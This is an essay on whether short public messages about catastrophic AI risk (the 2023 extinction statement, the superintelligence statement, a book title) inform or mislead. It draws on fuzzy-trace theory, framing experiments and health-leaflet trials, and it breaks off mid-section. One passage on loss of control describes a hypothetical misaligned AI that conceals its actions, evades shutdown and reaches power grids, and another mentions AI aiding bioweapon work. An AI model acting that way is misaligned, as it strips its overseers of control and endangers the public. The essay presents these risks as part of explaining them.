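# Does simplified public messaging about AI risk improve or distort understanding?

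## What is a simplified message about AI risk, and what counts as understanding it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or deaths on a vast scale. Researchers, company executives and campaigners argue about it at book length, but most of the public encounters it through short messages. These are slogans, sentences, headlines or single numbers offered in place of a fuller account. They always leave something out, and how much that matters depends on what readers fill in for themselves and what they needed to understand.

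### Three short messages

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or date, and it does not explain how AI would cause extinction or what governments should do to prevent it. It also does not mention that other researchers disagree.

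The Center left these things out on purpose. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies, and thought that a long list of interventions "dilutes the message". Hendrycks also told Fortune that longer statements give people small details to object to. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that a sentence with no concrete actions suited company leaders who wanted to keep their options open. Whatever the motive, wording broad enough for signatories with different fears also lets a reader who dreads engineered viruses and one who dreads runaway machines each find their own worry in it.

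The signatories ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, but did not claim that it is as likely as nuclear war. Yet the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose described it as on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars. So on the day of publication, a claim about priority was already being presented as a claim about the size of the danger. Some AI researchers rejected even the claim about priority. In the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues granted that a rogue superintelligence could conceivably wipe out humanity, but called this extremely unlikely and argued that it does not belong beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

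In October 2025 another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose message is almost entirely a remedy. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) until there is a broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The call itself names no harm. Only the preamble mentions extinction, lost liberties and economic obsolescence, and that companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, so anyone who passes on the call alone leaves all of that out. Neither part gives a probability. The demand for consensus implies that scientists do not yet agree that superintelligence can be safe, but readers have to infer this.

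Signatories disagree even about what the statement calls for. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". A pollster who finds that the public agrees with the statement therefore still doesn't know which policy the public wants.

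The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a short version of the book's thesis. In the text, they specify that "it" is an artificial superintelligence, and that everyone dies if the builders use anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding. The title omits both details, so a reader who takes "it" to mean AI in general could reasonably conclude that somebody has already built it. The title also gives no cause and implies no remedy except not building it, whereas in the text Yudkowsky and Soares insist that "the situation is not hopeless". In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they decline to give a date, which they class among the "hard calls" that they cannot make.

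The title expresses a certainty that even some allies hesitate to share. *Book Review*, though sympathetic, restores the missing conditions and would put "probably" before "dies". Asterisk's *More Was Possible* notes that AI safety advocates widely expect a superintelligence to be capable of world domination but disagree more about whether extinction would follow. It also gives the best short argument against overlooking such differences, which is that different stories of how AI might take over support different research and different policies. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a harsher review, criticizes the book for offering parables where the title leads readers to expect evidence.

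### How AI could cause a catastrophe

None of the three messages includes a cause. Experts who take the possibility seriously describe two main routes. The simpler one is misuse, in which a person who wants to kill on a large scale gets help from AI. Biological weapons are the usual example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Attackers need materials as well as information, and the report says it is difficult to assess how much the need for materials still holds them back. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk* argues that once many people have access to a powerful technology, one of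 them is enough to do great harm.

The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers train AI on examples and feedback and cannot fully predict what it will learn. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what people intended. Misalignment is harmless in a game, but the fear concerns a far more capable system that can conceal its actions, evade shutdown, and access something like a power grid or a financial system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025,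 describes early signs of the necessary capabilities, at levels too low for loss of control. It also reports that experts are deeply divided, with some considering such scenarios implausible and others considering even extinction plausible.

### Four things a message can change

A person who reads a short message may learn something, come to think a catastrophe is more likely, feel more worried, or start to support a policy. Everyday terms often don't separate these effects. For example, according to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European report on food safety, "risk perception" includes beliefs, attitudes, judgements and feelings.

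Knowledge is what people can correctly report about AI risk, such as what superintelligence is and how it might do harm. Reciting the message is not enough, because people can remember its exact words without understanding its main point.

Perceived probability is the chance a person assigns to an event, and it means little unless the communicator and the audience have the same event in mind. *Ambiguity and Unintended Inferences About Risk Messages for COVID-19* reports that about 95% of participants understood "risk" as the chance of symptoms bad enough for hospital. But 60% also took "at increased risk" to mean a greater chance of catching the virus, and those people gave higher estimates of the chance of infection. The phrase "risk from AI" could refer to far more events than "risk" from COVID-19.

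How worried people feel about a risk need not match how large they judge it to be. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* measured comprehension, judged risk and emotional response separately in a survey of about 700 people. When participants saw a person's risk of death next to the average risks for different ages, they judged the risk to be slightly lower, but their emotional response did not change significantly. Because the drop was small and the overall statistical test narrowly missed the usual threshold, the result is a reason to measure these outcomes separately, but it does not prove that they diverge.

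Policy support is a preference about what governments or companies should do, and it depends on values as well as estimates of risk. One person may find a 2% chance of extinction intolerable and want a ban, while another puts the chance at 50% and opposes a ban as unenforceable. A shift in one outcome is therefore poor evidence of a shift in another. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the median estimate among people at a Harvard talk rose from 50% to 70%. That is a change in perceived probability, and it doesn't establish what the audience learned.

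Suppose a bus driver answers some questions about AI, sees a poster a week later with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then answers the same questions again. His worry has risen from 3 to 7 on a ten-point scale, and he now wants the bus company to remove the chatbot from its timetable page. But he still thinks "it" means robots, still has no idea how they would kill everyone, and still puts the chance that they will do so in his lifetime at 5%. The poster has raised his worry and given him a policy preference that has no bearing on superintelligence, without improving his understanding of the risk. A survey that measured only worry would count the poster as a success.

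The reverse could happen too. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* offers speakers a two-sentence version: many experts believe people will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and there is a good chance nobody will be able to control them. After reading that, the driver might know what "it" is and roughly why people fear it, without being any more worried than before.

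### Accuracy about an event that has never happened

A belief about risk is easiest to check when there is a track record. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* describes two standards that psychologists use for judgements of probability. With a correspondence criterion, they compare a person's estimate with an independent measure, such as how often the event occurs. With a coherence criterion, they check whether the person's estimates obey the rules of probability theory. AI has never caused human extinction, so we can't check an estimate of 5% or 50% against how often it happens. Accuracy has to mean something else here, and later sections use five tests of it.

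Agreement with known facts is the most straightforward measure of understanding. Although the catastrophe is hypothetical, people can be right or wrong about many related facts. For example, nobody has built a superintelligence, several leading companies have said they intend to, and prominent AI researchers disagree about the 2023 statement.

Coherence between a person's own answers needs no outside record at all. The book's title makes a good exercise because it is a conditional. Let S be the event that someone builds a superintelligence this century, and let E be the event that this superintelligence kills everyone. E cannot happen without S, so

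P(E) = P(S) × P(E given S).

Someone who accepts the title outright sets the last term at 1. If they think there is a 30% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence this century, they must put E at 30%. An answer of 90% would suggest that they had mistaken a claim about what would happen if it were built for a forecast of what will happen.

Coherent answers can still be wrong. A person who answers 0% to everything, for example, is perfectly coherent. There is some evidence that coherence and accuracy go together, though earlier studies had found no link. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) had novices, occasional players and experts judge probabilities in poker, and found that the more coherent judges tended to be more accurate. But poker has known odds and gives players constant practice. AI risk offers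 neither, so coherent answers about it are only weak evidence of understanding, although incoherent ones are still a fair sign of confusion.

People who cannot give a sensible percentage may still rank risks correctly if the question specifies what to rank them by. Cyberattacks that use AI are far more likely than extinction over the coming year, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents that criminal groups already carry them out. Extinction ranks higher by severity. The 2023 statement is about priority, but there is no agreed order of priority to test against, and Richards and colleagues dispute the statement on this point. A fair test uses only pairs of risks that informed people on both sides would rank the same way.

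A person has a correct idea of the mechanism if they can describe in a sentence or two how the harm would come about. The bus driver would pass if he said that a terrorist might use AI to help make a virus, or that a system might pursue something its makers never intended and resist being switched off. "The machines will wake up and hate us" is a worse answer, because the capabilities that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists for loss of control don't depend on any assumption about consciousness. A person can pass without believing in the risk. Richards and colleagues would fully meet the standard because they work through what a rogue AI would need before it could do without people, including automated mines, power plants and chip factories, even though they conclude that the whole scenario is very unlikely.

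The loosest test of understanding is whether a person's estimate of the risk falls within the range of expert opinion. Experts differ so widely that almost any estimate short of complete certainty will be close to some expert's, and a person whose estimate fits may only have guessed luckily. A more informative test is whether people know that experts disagree, and in what direction. They could not learn this from the 22-word statement of 2023 or from the book's title.

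## How does fuzzy-trace theory say people turn a message into a judgement?

Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd have developed since about 1990, holds that people store the wording of a message and its meaning separately, so they can remember a message and still miss its point. It also holds that people usually base their judgements on the simplest meaning that lets them decide. If this is right, the success of a short message about AI depends on the meaning readers take from it, and extra detail may change very little.

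### Two memories of one message

In Reyna and Brainerd's terms, gist is the bottom-line meaning a person takes from information, and a verbatim representation is a memory of the exact words or numbers. Earlier language researchers drew the same distinction but assumed that people take in the words first, extract the meaning and then forget the words. Reyna (2012) argues in *A new intuitionism* that people instead form the two memories in parallel and independently.

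Much of the evidence comes from studies of memory for sentences. For example, people read that the bird is in the cage and that the cage is under the table. Later, many of them "recognize" the sentence "The bird is under the table", which they never saw. If people built meaning out of remembered words, those who remembered the original sentences best should also be the most likely to accept the inference. Reyna and her colleagues found no such relationship when they tested people soon after reading. After a week, people who recognized the original sentences were also more likely to accept the inference, because by then they were using gist to judge both. When the researchers repeated the sentences and tested people immediately, those who remembered the wording best were less likely to accept the inference, because they used that memory to reject it. All three results would be hard to explain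 if people had only a single store of memories.

Verbatim memory also fades faster than gist memory. Reyna concludes that, other things being equal, a truthful witness will be less consistent from one interview to the next than a witness with a false memory, because the false memory rested on gist from the start. Memory for public messages can fade in the same way. Someone who read the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* and recalls a month later that "experts said AI is as dangerous as nuclear war" remembers a gist but has forgotten the wording, which made no such comparison.

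### The simplest meaning that settles the choice

People form several gists of the same information, at different levels of precision. A categorical gist sorts things into kinds, such as some or none, safe or unsafe. An ordinal gist ranks them as more or less. Exact quantities are more precise than either. Reyna claims that adults try the categorical gist first and move to something more precise only if it does not distinguish between the options, even when they have the exact figures in front of them.

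People choosing between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million can't separate the options by category, because both offer some money or no money. They therefore make a finer comparison, notice that one prize is bigger, and take the $5 million gamble. They don't need to multiply each prize by its probability, though doing so would lead to the same choice ($500,000 on average against $110,000).

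People can put the same number in different categories depending on what it describes. A 20% chance is low for rain but high for a heart attack. Researchers therefore measure gist with coarse questions. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, a study of flu vaccination, asked people whether the vaccine's overall risk to them was none, low, medium or high. According to the paper, the theory treats gist as what is left once someone has understood the information, though it is often misread as a mental shortcut or an impulsive first reaction.

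To make a decision from a gist, a person also needs a value to apply to it. Reyna thinks that people hold their values in equally simple terms, such as "saving some people is better than saving none". The gist brings the value to mind, and emotion comes in at the same point. A woman who grasps that she carries a gene for a fatal illness may feel dread without overestimating her chance of falling ill, so a rise in worry does not prove that someone has misjudged the odds.

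### The disease problem

The best-known test of these ideas is a puzzle that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people, and there are two programmes to choose from. Programme A saves 200 people for certain. Programme B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving no one. On average, B saves

(1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200 people.

A second group of participants reads about deaths instead. Under programme C, 400 people die. Under programme D there is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die, which averages

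(1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 600) = 400 deaths.

Programme C is programme A reworded, and D is B reworded. All four programmes leave 200 survivors on average. Yet people who read about lives saved tend to take the sure option, while people who read about deaths are much more willing to gamble. This is a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts differently.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this framing effect with prospect theory, in which each additional life saved counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people does not feel three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. Each additional death also counts for a little less, so the gamble looks better when the outcomes are described as deaths.

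Reyna and Brainerd explain this without numbers. Reduced to categories, programme A is "some people live" and programme B is "some people live, or none do". They differ only in the possibility that no one lives, which anyone who values life will want to avoid. In the other version, C is "some people die" and D is "some people die, or none do". Here the difference is the possibility that no one dies, which is attractive, so people gamble on D.

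Researchers can test the two theories against each other by deleting half of the gamble. In prospect theory, removing the chance of saving no one should make no difference, because that chance is multiplied by zero lives saved. In fuzzy-trace theory, the framing effect depends on the contrast between saving some people and saving none. Without the chance of saving no one, people compare "200 saved" with "a 1/3 chance that 600 are saved". Both options mean saving some people, so the effect should vanish. If the experimenter deletes the other half instead, people compare "200 saved" with "a 2/3 chance that no one is saved", and the effect should grow. Reyna reports both results from experiments whose introductions stated the missing half, so participants didn't have to guess it. She and Brainerd also replaced the numbers with vague words such as "some". The framing effect survived and was largest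 when no numbers were left, which is hard to explain if the effect comes from how people perceive numbers.

### A framing effect that should not be there

In the classic problem, the gamble is described with both its outcomes, but the sure option is described only by its good side in one version and only by its bad side in the other. For example, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. Earlier studies had generally found that the framing effect disappeared when researchers spelled out both sides of both options. This is consistent with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that full descriptions set up categorical comparisons that favour opposite options and cancel out.

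DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested every combination of options described by their good side, their bad side or both, which made nine wordings about gains and nine about losses. Each of the 906 online participants and 521 students read one of the 18 wordings and made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Pairing each gain wording with each loss wording gave 81 possible framing effects. The journal version, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, reports that the wording explained a good deal of the variation in these effects, but that a considerable effect remained. Even with complete descriptions, the effect was about half its standard size.

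That last finding came from only 97 people, and the sure option had always come first. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. The sample matched the census on most characteristics, but not on education. This time the options appeared in random order, and 477 people saw the complete descriptions.

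| Wording of the options in DeKay's replication | Chose the gamble, gains | Chose the gamble, losses | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem | 24% | 48% | +24 |
| Zero part of the gamble deleted | 37% | 30% | −7 |
| Non-zero part of the gamble deleted | 11% | 82% | +71 |
| Both options complete | 25% | 35% | +10 |

The two deletions had much the effects Reyna and Brainerd would predict. Removing the zero part eliminated the usual effect (the slight reversal could be noise, since about 60 people saw each wording), and removing the non-zero part tripled it. But the theory predicts no gap in the bottom row, where there was one of ten points. DeKay tested three versions of fuzzy-trace theory, because the published theory doesn't specify how people compare "400 people will not be saved" with "no people will be saved". All three predicted choices reasonably well, but none explained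 the gap.

A rival theory, the explicated valence account, says that people compare how positive or negative the descriptions of the options are. It explained the leftover effect once DeKay adjusted it to treat "400 people will not be saved" as less bad than "no people will be saved". DeKay suggests that all theories of this kind should become less categorical and allow for degrees of good and bad.

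The result shows that the contrast between some and none does not fully explain framing. It also makes the deletion experiments weaker evidence for gist in particular, because the rival account predicts the same outcome. Prospect theory does worse, because it does not predict that deletions have any effect. These experiments do not test whether people store words and meaning separately, because participants did not have to remember anything.

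For public messages, I would worry more about the three versions. If theorists cannot predict how people will compare two short phrases about lives, they cannot predict which gist readers will take from a sentence about superintelligence, and someone will have to ask the readers.

The replication also shows that what a message leaves out can change people's choices. Within the gain wordings alone, people chose the gamble 11% of the time when they read, in the terms of the 600-person problem, "200 saved" against "a 2/3 chance that no one is saved". They chose it 62% of the time when they read "400 not saved" against "a 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved". Every phrase was true, and the two versions described the same programmes with different parts left out.

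### Why a number still needs a meaning

Suppose a drug cuts pain by 30%, from 7 to 4.9 on a ten-point scale. The drug makes the pain bearable for a patient who can bear anything below 6. A patient whose limit is 4 would still find it unbearable, and one whose limit is 8 could already bear it without the drug. The 30% figure is exact and correct for all three patients, but none of them can tell from it alone whether the drug is worth taking.

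Fuzzy-trace theorists conclude that doctors, who have seen many patients with the same complaint, should help patients work out what a risk figure means for them. They defend phrases such as "serious possibility" for similar reasons. People who hear an estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, often called P(doom), face the same problem as patients. If the estimate is 10%, they still have to decide whether that is low, as it would be for rain, or appallingly high, as it would be for a plane crash.

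### Experts and everyone else

Reyna holds that people rely more on gist, the simple meaning of information rather than its details, as they grow up and as they gain expertise. *Defogging Climate Change Communication* describes a study of this pattern in medicine.

 According to that article, expert cardiologists separated high-risk from low-risk patients better than medical students did, while using fewer kinds of information.

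Relying on gist also causes errors of its own. When young children are told that Paul and Harry are friends, and that Harry and Sam are friends, they correctly deny that Paul and Sam must be friends. Older children more often think that they must be, because they know how friendships tend to go. Young children also show little or no framing effect in problems where adults show a clear one. Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, accepts that some biases grow with experience, but argues that they go together with healthier outcomes in life.

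Expertise matters because two people can hold equally simple views for very different reasons. In 2002, American intelligence agencies disagreed about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. A centrifuge for enriching uranium would spin the tubes at 90,000 revolutions per minute, and in tests they failed at 96,000 or a little more. Engineers at the Department of Energy concluded that the tubes were not strong enough because they could not run at 90,000 for long, though anyone comparing only the two figures would conclude that they were. A comparison in the Senate's later report gives people who are not engineers both the gist and the reason for it: revving a car to 6,500 revolutions per minute briefly does not prove that it could cross the country that way.

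The Central Intelligence Agency held that the tubes were probably for centrifuges. The Department of Energy called that use credible but unlikely, and its view did not prevail. Analysts at a third agency found the CIA's presentation very compelling. Fuzzy-trace theorists interpret this as people favouring a simple category over a ranking of likelihoods. However, the Department's assessments also had a limited circulation, so the two views did not compete on equal terms.

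### A defensible gist and a poor choice

Campaigns against the overuse of antibiotics usually explain that the drugs kill bacteria but not viruses, on the assumption that patients ask for antibiotics because they don't know this. Researchers tested that assumption with 113 patients in the emergency department of a large urban hospital. They found that 48% agreed with statements that treated all germs alike, but 76% agreed with statements that amounted to "why not take a risk?"

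That reasoning has the same structure as the deaths version of the disease problem. The patient will stay ill without the drug, but may either stay ill or get better with it. A person who knows the drug probably won't work can still prefer it because it offers a chance of recovery, so there is no factual mistake for a leaflet to correct.

The choice is poor because the comparison leaves out the harms of antibiotics, which have side effects and breed resistant bacteria when overused. A better gist would be that taking them leaves a sick patient with either the same problem or a worse one. Doctors appear to reason like their patients. Among 69 clinicians whose prescribing rates ranged from 7% to 91% of visits, those who saw the decision as "why not take a risk?" had about 28% higher odds of prescribing, and those who agreed more strongly that antibiotics may be harmful had lower odds. Both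 studies show only an association. Agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire does not prove that the thought drove the decision, and some of the clinicians' patients had pneumonia, for which antibiotics may be the right treatment.

Someone with a fatal illness could make the same argument for building superintelligence quickly. Without it they will die, and with it they will either die or be cured. This argument doesn't depend on a cure being likely, so a better reply is that superintelligence might also kill people who were never ill.

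### A gist is not a slogan

Fuzzy-trace theory does not recommend short, punchy messages, though it can seem to, partly because "gist" has two meanings. *Marshaling the gist of and gists in messages to protect science* distinguishes the gist *of* a message, which is in somebody's head, from a gist *in* a message, which is a summary sentence on the page and the only one of the two that a writer controls.

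Reyna and her colleagues say that sentence must be accurate and come with its rationale, so that a patient who hears that a 20% risk of a heart attack is high also hears why. People often need a little background knowledge first, and the facts behind the sentence should be available to anyone who wants to check them. A label such as "high risk" is not enough on its own, because people who don't see the reason for it are less likely to remember or understand it.

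In fuzzy-trace theory, getting the gist of a message means understanding the reasoning behind it, not just remembering the words. A poster about HIV could say "It only takes once" without explaining why. Fuzzy-trace researchers designed a sex-education course around such lines and later tested it in a trial. Teachers in the course also gave the actual probabilities, which are low, and explained that antibiotics cannot cure a viral infection, so students were told why a single exposure matters. Similarly, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a slogan to anyone who has seen only the cover. A reader who can explain why its authors expect a superintelligence to escape control has a gist, whether or not they accept it.

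Research outside fuzzy-trace theory also supports giving people explanations rather than bare facts. The Psychonomic Society's *A little explanation goes a long way (and further than facts)* summarizes a review by Kara Weisman and Ellen Markman, who found that attempts to change behaviour with correct facts had often failed and that simple, coherent explanations worked better. Their examples include hand-washing, vaccination and finishing a course of antibiotics.

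Whoever chooses the gist has a lot of power over the decision. Fuzzy-trace theorists answer this objection by saying that a gist does not dictate a choice, because people apply their own values to it. They also think that the usual remedy, giving every framing equal space, leaves patients with a vague impression of pros and cons and no idea what the facts add up to. They would rather have panels of experienced doctors and patients agree on what a decision means for most people, and state the main exceptions. This is persuasive for knee surgery, which thousands of people have had. Nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence, and a panel on AI risk would probably disagree about the gist itself.

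### When false stories make better sense

If people decide based on meaning, a false message can persuade them more than a true one. Reyna argues in *A scientific theory of gist communication and misinformation resistance* (2021) that misinformation can be more compelling than information when it offers an interpretation of reality that makes better sense than the facts do. For example, a parent whose child falls ill soon after a vaccination wants to know why, and "the vaccine did it" offers an explanation that a table of adverse-event rates does not. Reyna describes the two sides as being in a "battle for the gist", so a health agency cannot prevail just by publishing more data.

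The main field evidence concerns the measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014. Broniatowski, Hilyard and Dredze, in *Effective vaccine communication during the disneyland measles outbreak* (2016), studied 4,581 news articles and counted how often people shared each on Facebook. According to slides published by the US health department, HHS (2018), the articles came from a collection of 39,351, and online workers recorded whether each contained statistics about viruses or vaccines and whether it contained a gist, meaning a summary opinion for or against vaccination. One gist was that parents who refuse vaccines because of side effects can endanger other people, including vaccinated ones.

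Articles with statistics and articles with a gist were both more likely to be shared at least once. Among shared articles, only having a gist was associated with more shares. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that articles that said something positive about both sides' points of view were shared 58 times more often than others. A few viral articles could produce a ratio that large, but it is still some evidence that an article can be widely shared without ignoring the other side.

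These findings support Reyna's argument only in part. The researchers measured sharing rather than belief, and they coded the sentences in articles rather than what readers understood. Because "gist" here meant an opinion about vaccination, people may have shared the articles for the opinion rather than its clarity. The study shows that articles with a bottom line were shared more than articles without one. True articles can have a bottom line too, so this doesn't show that false articles are shared more than true ones.

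Experiments can give better evidence about causes. In *The role of mental representation in sharing misinformation online*, Broniatowski, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) combined two experiments with two further studies of Facebook data. They started from the premise that most people value the truth and share what seems true to them, so a correction has to change what a story seems to mean. George Washington University's *Explaining the Gist of Why Misinformation Is False* reports that telling people the bottom-line reason a claim is false may help to curb its spread. A fact-check that only labels a story "false" doesn't give the reader another account of what happened.

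## Do health messages built on the gist improve knowledge and decisions?

Randomised trials of gist-based health messages have had mixed results. A sex-education course changed the behaviour teenagers reported, but a leaflet about cancer screening sent to more than 80,000 people made no detectable difference to how many took the test.

### The teaching behind "it only takes once"

The sex-education course, Reducing the Risk Plus, adapts an established American curriculum called Reducing the Risk. Valerie Reyna and Britain Mills published a trial of it in 2014. CDC's *Reducing the Risk Plus (RTR+)* (2016), a summary by the US public health agency, reports that they randomly assigned 734 people aged 14 to 19 in Arizona, Texas and New York to one of three courses. The new course had 291 students, the original had 232, and a course on communication skills that did not cover sex had 211. The researchers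 surveyed the participants for a year afterwards.

The old and new curricula taught the same facts about risk. But a teenager who weighs the low risk of a single act against the benefits may decide to go ahead. Besides "it only takes once", the new course therefore taught that "even low risks add up to 100 percent" for people who keep taking them, an example given in *Gist, not rational analysis, cuts risky behavior* (Booker, 2014).

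Strictly, the second line is false. Suppose that each act carries a 1% risk, and that the acts are independent. The chance of at least one bad outcome after n acts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which comes to 63% after 100 acts and 99.3% after 500, but never reaches 100%. For a risk of this size, the line still gives a better idea of the danger than "1%" does. If the risk were 0.01% per act, the total after 500 acts would be only about 5%, and the same line would mislead. It suits pregnancy, which is nearly certain within a year of repeated unprotected sex, better than it suits a rare infection.

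The gist-based course did better than the communication course on 17 of 26 outcomes, and the original curriculum did better than the communication course on 12. The gist-based course also did better than the original curriculum on nine. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 26, so it is a poor explanation for 17. Many of the outcomes overlap, though, because they measure related attitudes to sex and condoms. A year later, the gist group was still ahead of the communication group on 12 outcomes.

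Knowledge and reported behaviour both improved. Among students who had not had sex when the trial began, the odds of starting were 84% lower in the gist group than in the communication group. CDC lists this result as significant only at the 5% level, so the margin of error around such a large effect must be wide. The number of sexual partners also rose more slowly in the gist group. Students reported their own behaviour, however, and teenagers who had just spent weeks discussing reasons to wait may have been more willing to say they had waited. The course also seems to have affected ages differently. Compared with communication students of the same age, 14-year-olds in the gist group saw fewer benefits in sex, but 18-year-olds saw more.

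The CDC describes the course as eight two-hour sessions over two to three weeks, with group discussions and role plays, while Booker gives the total as 14 hours. Students also practised recalling their own values at the moment of decision, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the gist from the effect of that practice. It also had no group that saw only the short phrases. The trial is therefore good evidence for the whole course, but it provides very little evidence that one of the slogans would work on a poster.

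### Testing a leaflet on readers

A leaflet is closer to what AI campaigners can afford. The best-documented example comes from England, where in 2012 the National Health Service (NHS) was posting a bowel-cancer test to people aged 60 to 74 every two years. The test checked stool samples, collected at home, for hidden blood. In the programme's first years, 61% of people in the least deprived fifth of areas took part, against 35% in the most deprived fifth. Researchers suspected that the official booklet, *Bowel Cancer Screening: The Facts*, contributed to this gap, because it was about 16 pages long and many people in deprived areas struggle with reading and numbers.

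In *The development and testing of a brief (‘gist-based’) supplementary colorectal cancer screening*, Smith, Wolf and colleagues (2013) describe how they produced a shorter leaflet. They asked cancer specialists which information was essential and put that first. They removed the claim that the test prevents bowel cancer, because the evidence for that was unconvincing, and kept the claim that it finds the disease early. They then tested the leaflet on 28 people in three rounds, with new readers each time. At least 80% of the readers in a round had to judge each of eight statements correctly as true or false.

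In the first round, too many readers failed to identify the statement "People with an abnormal result always have cancer" as false. The researchers added a sentence saying that an abnormal result does not always mean cancer, but too many people still got it wrong in the second round. The final version said that for most people the follow-up test will show no bowel cancer, and it set the text out in boxes. Enough readers understood this version. With only about ten people in each round, one or two answers could decide whether a statement passed. Even so, the testing revealed a serious misreading that the specialists' draft had allowed.

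*The effect of a supplementary (‘gist-based’) information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* (Smith, Raine and colleagues, 2014) reports the team's next study, a trial run by post. The team randomised 4,452 people aged 45 to 59 at four medical practices in northern England, three of them in deprived areas. Half received the official booklet alone, and half also received the leaflet. Usable questionnaires came back from 964 people, or 22%.

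Of those who had the leaflet, 95.2% showed adequate knowledge, compared with 90.9% of those who had only the booklet. That difference was statistically significant, but "adequate" meant at least five correct answers out of nine, and someone guessing "true" or "false" at random would have a 50% chance of reaching that. The average scores were closer, at 7.81 and 7.59 out of nine, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

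The leaflet improved knowledge of some facts more than others. The largest gain, 7.7 percentage points, was in knowledge of the age range that receives the test. Knowledge that the test lowers the risk of dying from bowel cancer rose by 3.6 points. But the share of people who knew that the test can miss cancer was almost the same in both groups, at 68.5% in the leaflet group and 68.4% in the other.

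The leaflet did not change what people planned to do, either. When asked to imagine that they had turned 60 and received the kit, 75.7% of the leaflet group and 73.8% of the booklet group said they would definitely use it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most respondents in both groups already favoured screening, which left little room for improvement. People who disliked the idea had probably not returned the questionnaire.

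### The leaflet in the national programme

The national trial began in November 2012, before the postal trial had finished. Over ten days of mailings, the screening programme sent 163,525 people either the usual booklet alone or the booklet with the leaflet, depending on the day their invitation went out. Nobody had to volunteer or fill in a questionnaire, so the result includes the people the postal trial missed. Smith, Wardle and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing the socioeconomic gradient in uptake of the NHS bowel cancer screening*, counted how many completed the test.

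| Group of people invited | Completed the test, booklet and leaflet | Completed the test, booklet only |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| Least deprived fifth of areas | 65.8% | 65.6% |
| Most deprived fifth of areas | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Invited for the first time | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| Invited before, never screened | 14.5% | 14.2% |
| Screened before | 85.2% | 85.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers had hoped to raise uptake by five points in the most deprived areas and by one point in the least deprived, and the trial was easily large enough to detect that. It cannot rule out a very small benefit. After adjustment for age, sex, region and screening history, the results were compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about one and a half points.

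The leaflet was one of four additions the programme tested. Wardle, von Wagner and colleagues (2016) report in *Effects of evidence-based strategies to reduce the socioeconomic gradient of uptake* that a leaflet of personal stories also had no effect. A line saying that the person's medical practice supported the programme raised uptake slightly, from 57.5% to 58.2%.

A new version of the reminder letter, with the banner "A reminder to you" and a short paragraph repeating the offer, also raised uptake. Among people who had not responded to the first invitation, uptake rose from 25.1% to 25.8%. It rose from 13.3% to 14.1% in the most deprived areas and barely changed in the least deprived, making the reminder the only one of the four to narrow the gap between them. Both gains became significant only after adjustment, and the margins of error overlap with the gist leaflet's, so the trials do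 not prove that a reminder works better. But the reminder did at least as well as the leaflet, even though it contained almost no information about cancer.

### Why the leaflet did not change behaviour

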